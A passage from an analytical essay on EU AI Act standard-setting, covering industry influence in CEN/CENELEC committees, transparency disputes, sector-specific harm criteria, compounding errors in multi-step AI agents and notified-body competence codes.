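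Both figures could be right. The questionnaire covered working groups and may have missed experts who did not answer. A self-employed consultant might also count as "independent" in one total and as industry in the other. The European Commission has no official figures, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

Even an accurate headcount would show only who had the opportunity to influence a standard. To test the claim of capture, researchers would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the names of the commenters' employers and clients. They could then see whether companies' amendments were accepted more often than others, and whether those amendments weakened protection. At present, CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in their work. Their code of conduct also forbids participants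 to reveal who said what, except in the official minutes or with consent. Outsiders can therefore comment on a finished draft but cannot trace the changes that led to it.

Some evidence counts against complete capture. An association for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and a trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The European Commission also declined to base the AI Act's quality management duties on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's. Companies that had already adopted the standard would presumably have preferred the Commission to accept it.

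But participation is expensive. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for work on standards of every kind, not just AI. A large technology company can assign several employees to one committee. Small AI companies share some of the critics' concerns, since Kilian and colleagues' interviewees also complained of unequal influence. Capture by large companies could therefore make standards too burdensome for smaller competitors, as well as too weak.

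Banking provides a clearer test of what happens when companies assess their own risks. German banks that used internal models for loans could hold less capital if the models predicted fewer defaults. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that these predictions were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was greater. The study examined estimates by individual banks rather than standards written by committees, but it is a good reason not to let a company choose both the threshold and the method of measuring whether it has been met.

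In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public. Anjinho found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but encouraged it to press them for more open procedures.

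The European Commission argued against applying its rules for official expert groups to standards committees, because members of such groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude AI providers and their technical expertise. That is a fair objection to barring companies but a weaker one to naming them, since disclosure would let industry experts keep contributing while readers judged the result. The Commission also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Transparency is also a problem outside Europe's committees. The published version of the UK nuclear report redacts its authors' names.

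Even if a sector body were open and balanced, its authority to write harm criteria would still be in question. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) accepted that bringing such rights into product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards. Engineers can reasonably advise on how reliably a camera detects pedestrians, but neither they nor an association of recruiters has special authority to decide how much worse a hiring tool may treat one ethnic group than others.

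### Uses that fall between sectors

Some uses have no sector body that could write criteria. No retail regulator has experience setting a tolerable error rate for advice about refunds, and a chatbot that offers companionship may belong to no regulated industry. Bisconti and Galisai's profiles for classes of use could help, because a profile for "customer service" or "companionship" would not need to match an industry. Someone would still have to convene a committee and pay for people without a commercial interest to attend.

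Other systems have several bodies with different priorities. In the United States, a triage aid may concern the FDA, a hospital accreditor and health insurers. The FDA might want the aid to miss fewer than 5% of urgent patients, while an insurer might want it to send fewer than 20% of non-urgent patients to hospital. Lowering the score at which the aid recommends hospital reduces missed emergencies but increases unnecessary visits. If no setting meets both limits, the aid cannot satisfy both criteria, even though each is reasonable. The common procedure would then need a rule for which takes priority.

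AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, pose a harder problem because one task can cross several sectors. An agent arranging a patient's discharge, for example, might summarise the medical record, check insurance cover, order medicine and book transport. If each of these four steps has an error in 2% of cases, the most its sector allows, and the errors are independent, nearly 8% of discharges (1 − 0.98⁴) will contain at least one error even though every step meets its own limit.

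Some failures would not appear in any of the four checks. For example, the agent might correctly read that the patient has HIV and then include this in the notes for the taxi driver. The medical summary and the booking are both accurate, but the harm comes from moving information from one to the other. An evaluator would have to test the whole task against a criterion for the patient's experience, and no sector body has clear responsibility for writing one.

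The EU's codes for notified bodies deal with the related problem of how to describe the competence an assessor needs. The 2026 amendment created one set of codes for products and biometric uses and another for technologies. An organisation applying to assess high-risk AI must use these codes to state which types of system it wants to cover.

| System | Product or use code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
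| Triage aid that predicts urgency from a table of vital signs | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0201, structured data |
| Triage aid that questions patients through a language model | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0301, generative AI |
| Lift with a camera that stops the doors closing on a passenger | AIP 0104, lifts | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Face recognition at a distance | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |

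The two triage aids share a product code but need different technical knowledge, while the lift and the face recognition system use similar technology in very different settings. The codes are combined because an assessor needs to understand both the technology and the setting. This arrangement suits a common procedure with sector criteria, but the codes determine only who may review a system, not how much harm the reviewer should accept.

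The codes also reproduce some gaps between sectors. The product list starts at AIP 0102 because machinery, which would have been 0101, has moved to its own law. Of the listed high-risk uses, only biometrics has codes, because providers of the others, including recruitment tools, assess their own systems. Agentic AI comes under AIH 0401, a category for emerging technologies that no other code covers. An agent built on a general-purpose model also seems to fit AIH 0301, so assessors may disagree about which code applies. A notified body with the codes for medical devices and generative AI might be able to review the discharge agent's clinical advice, but no product code covers the agent's insurance checks or taxi bookings.
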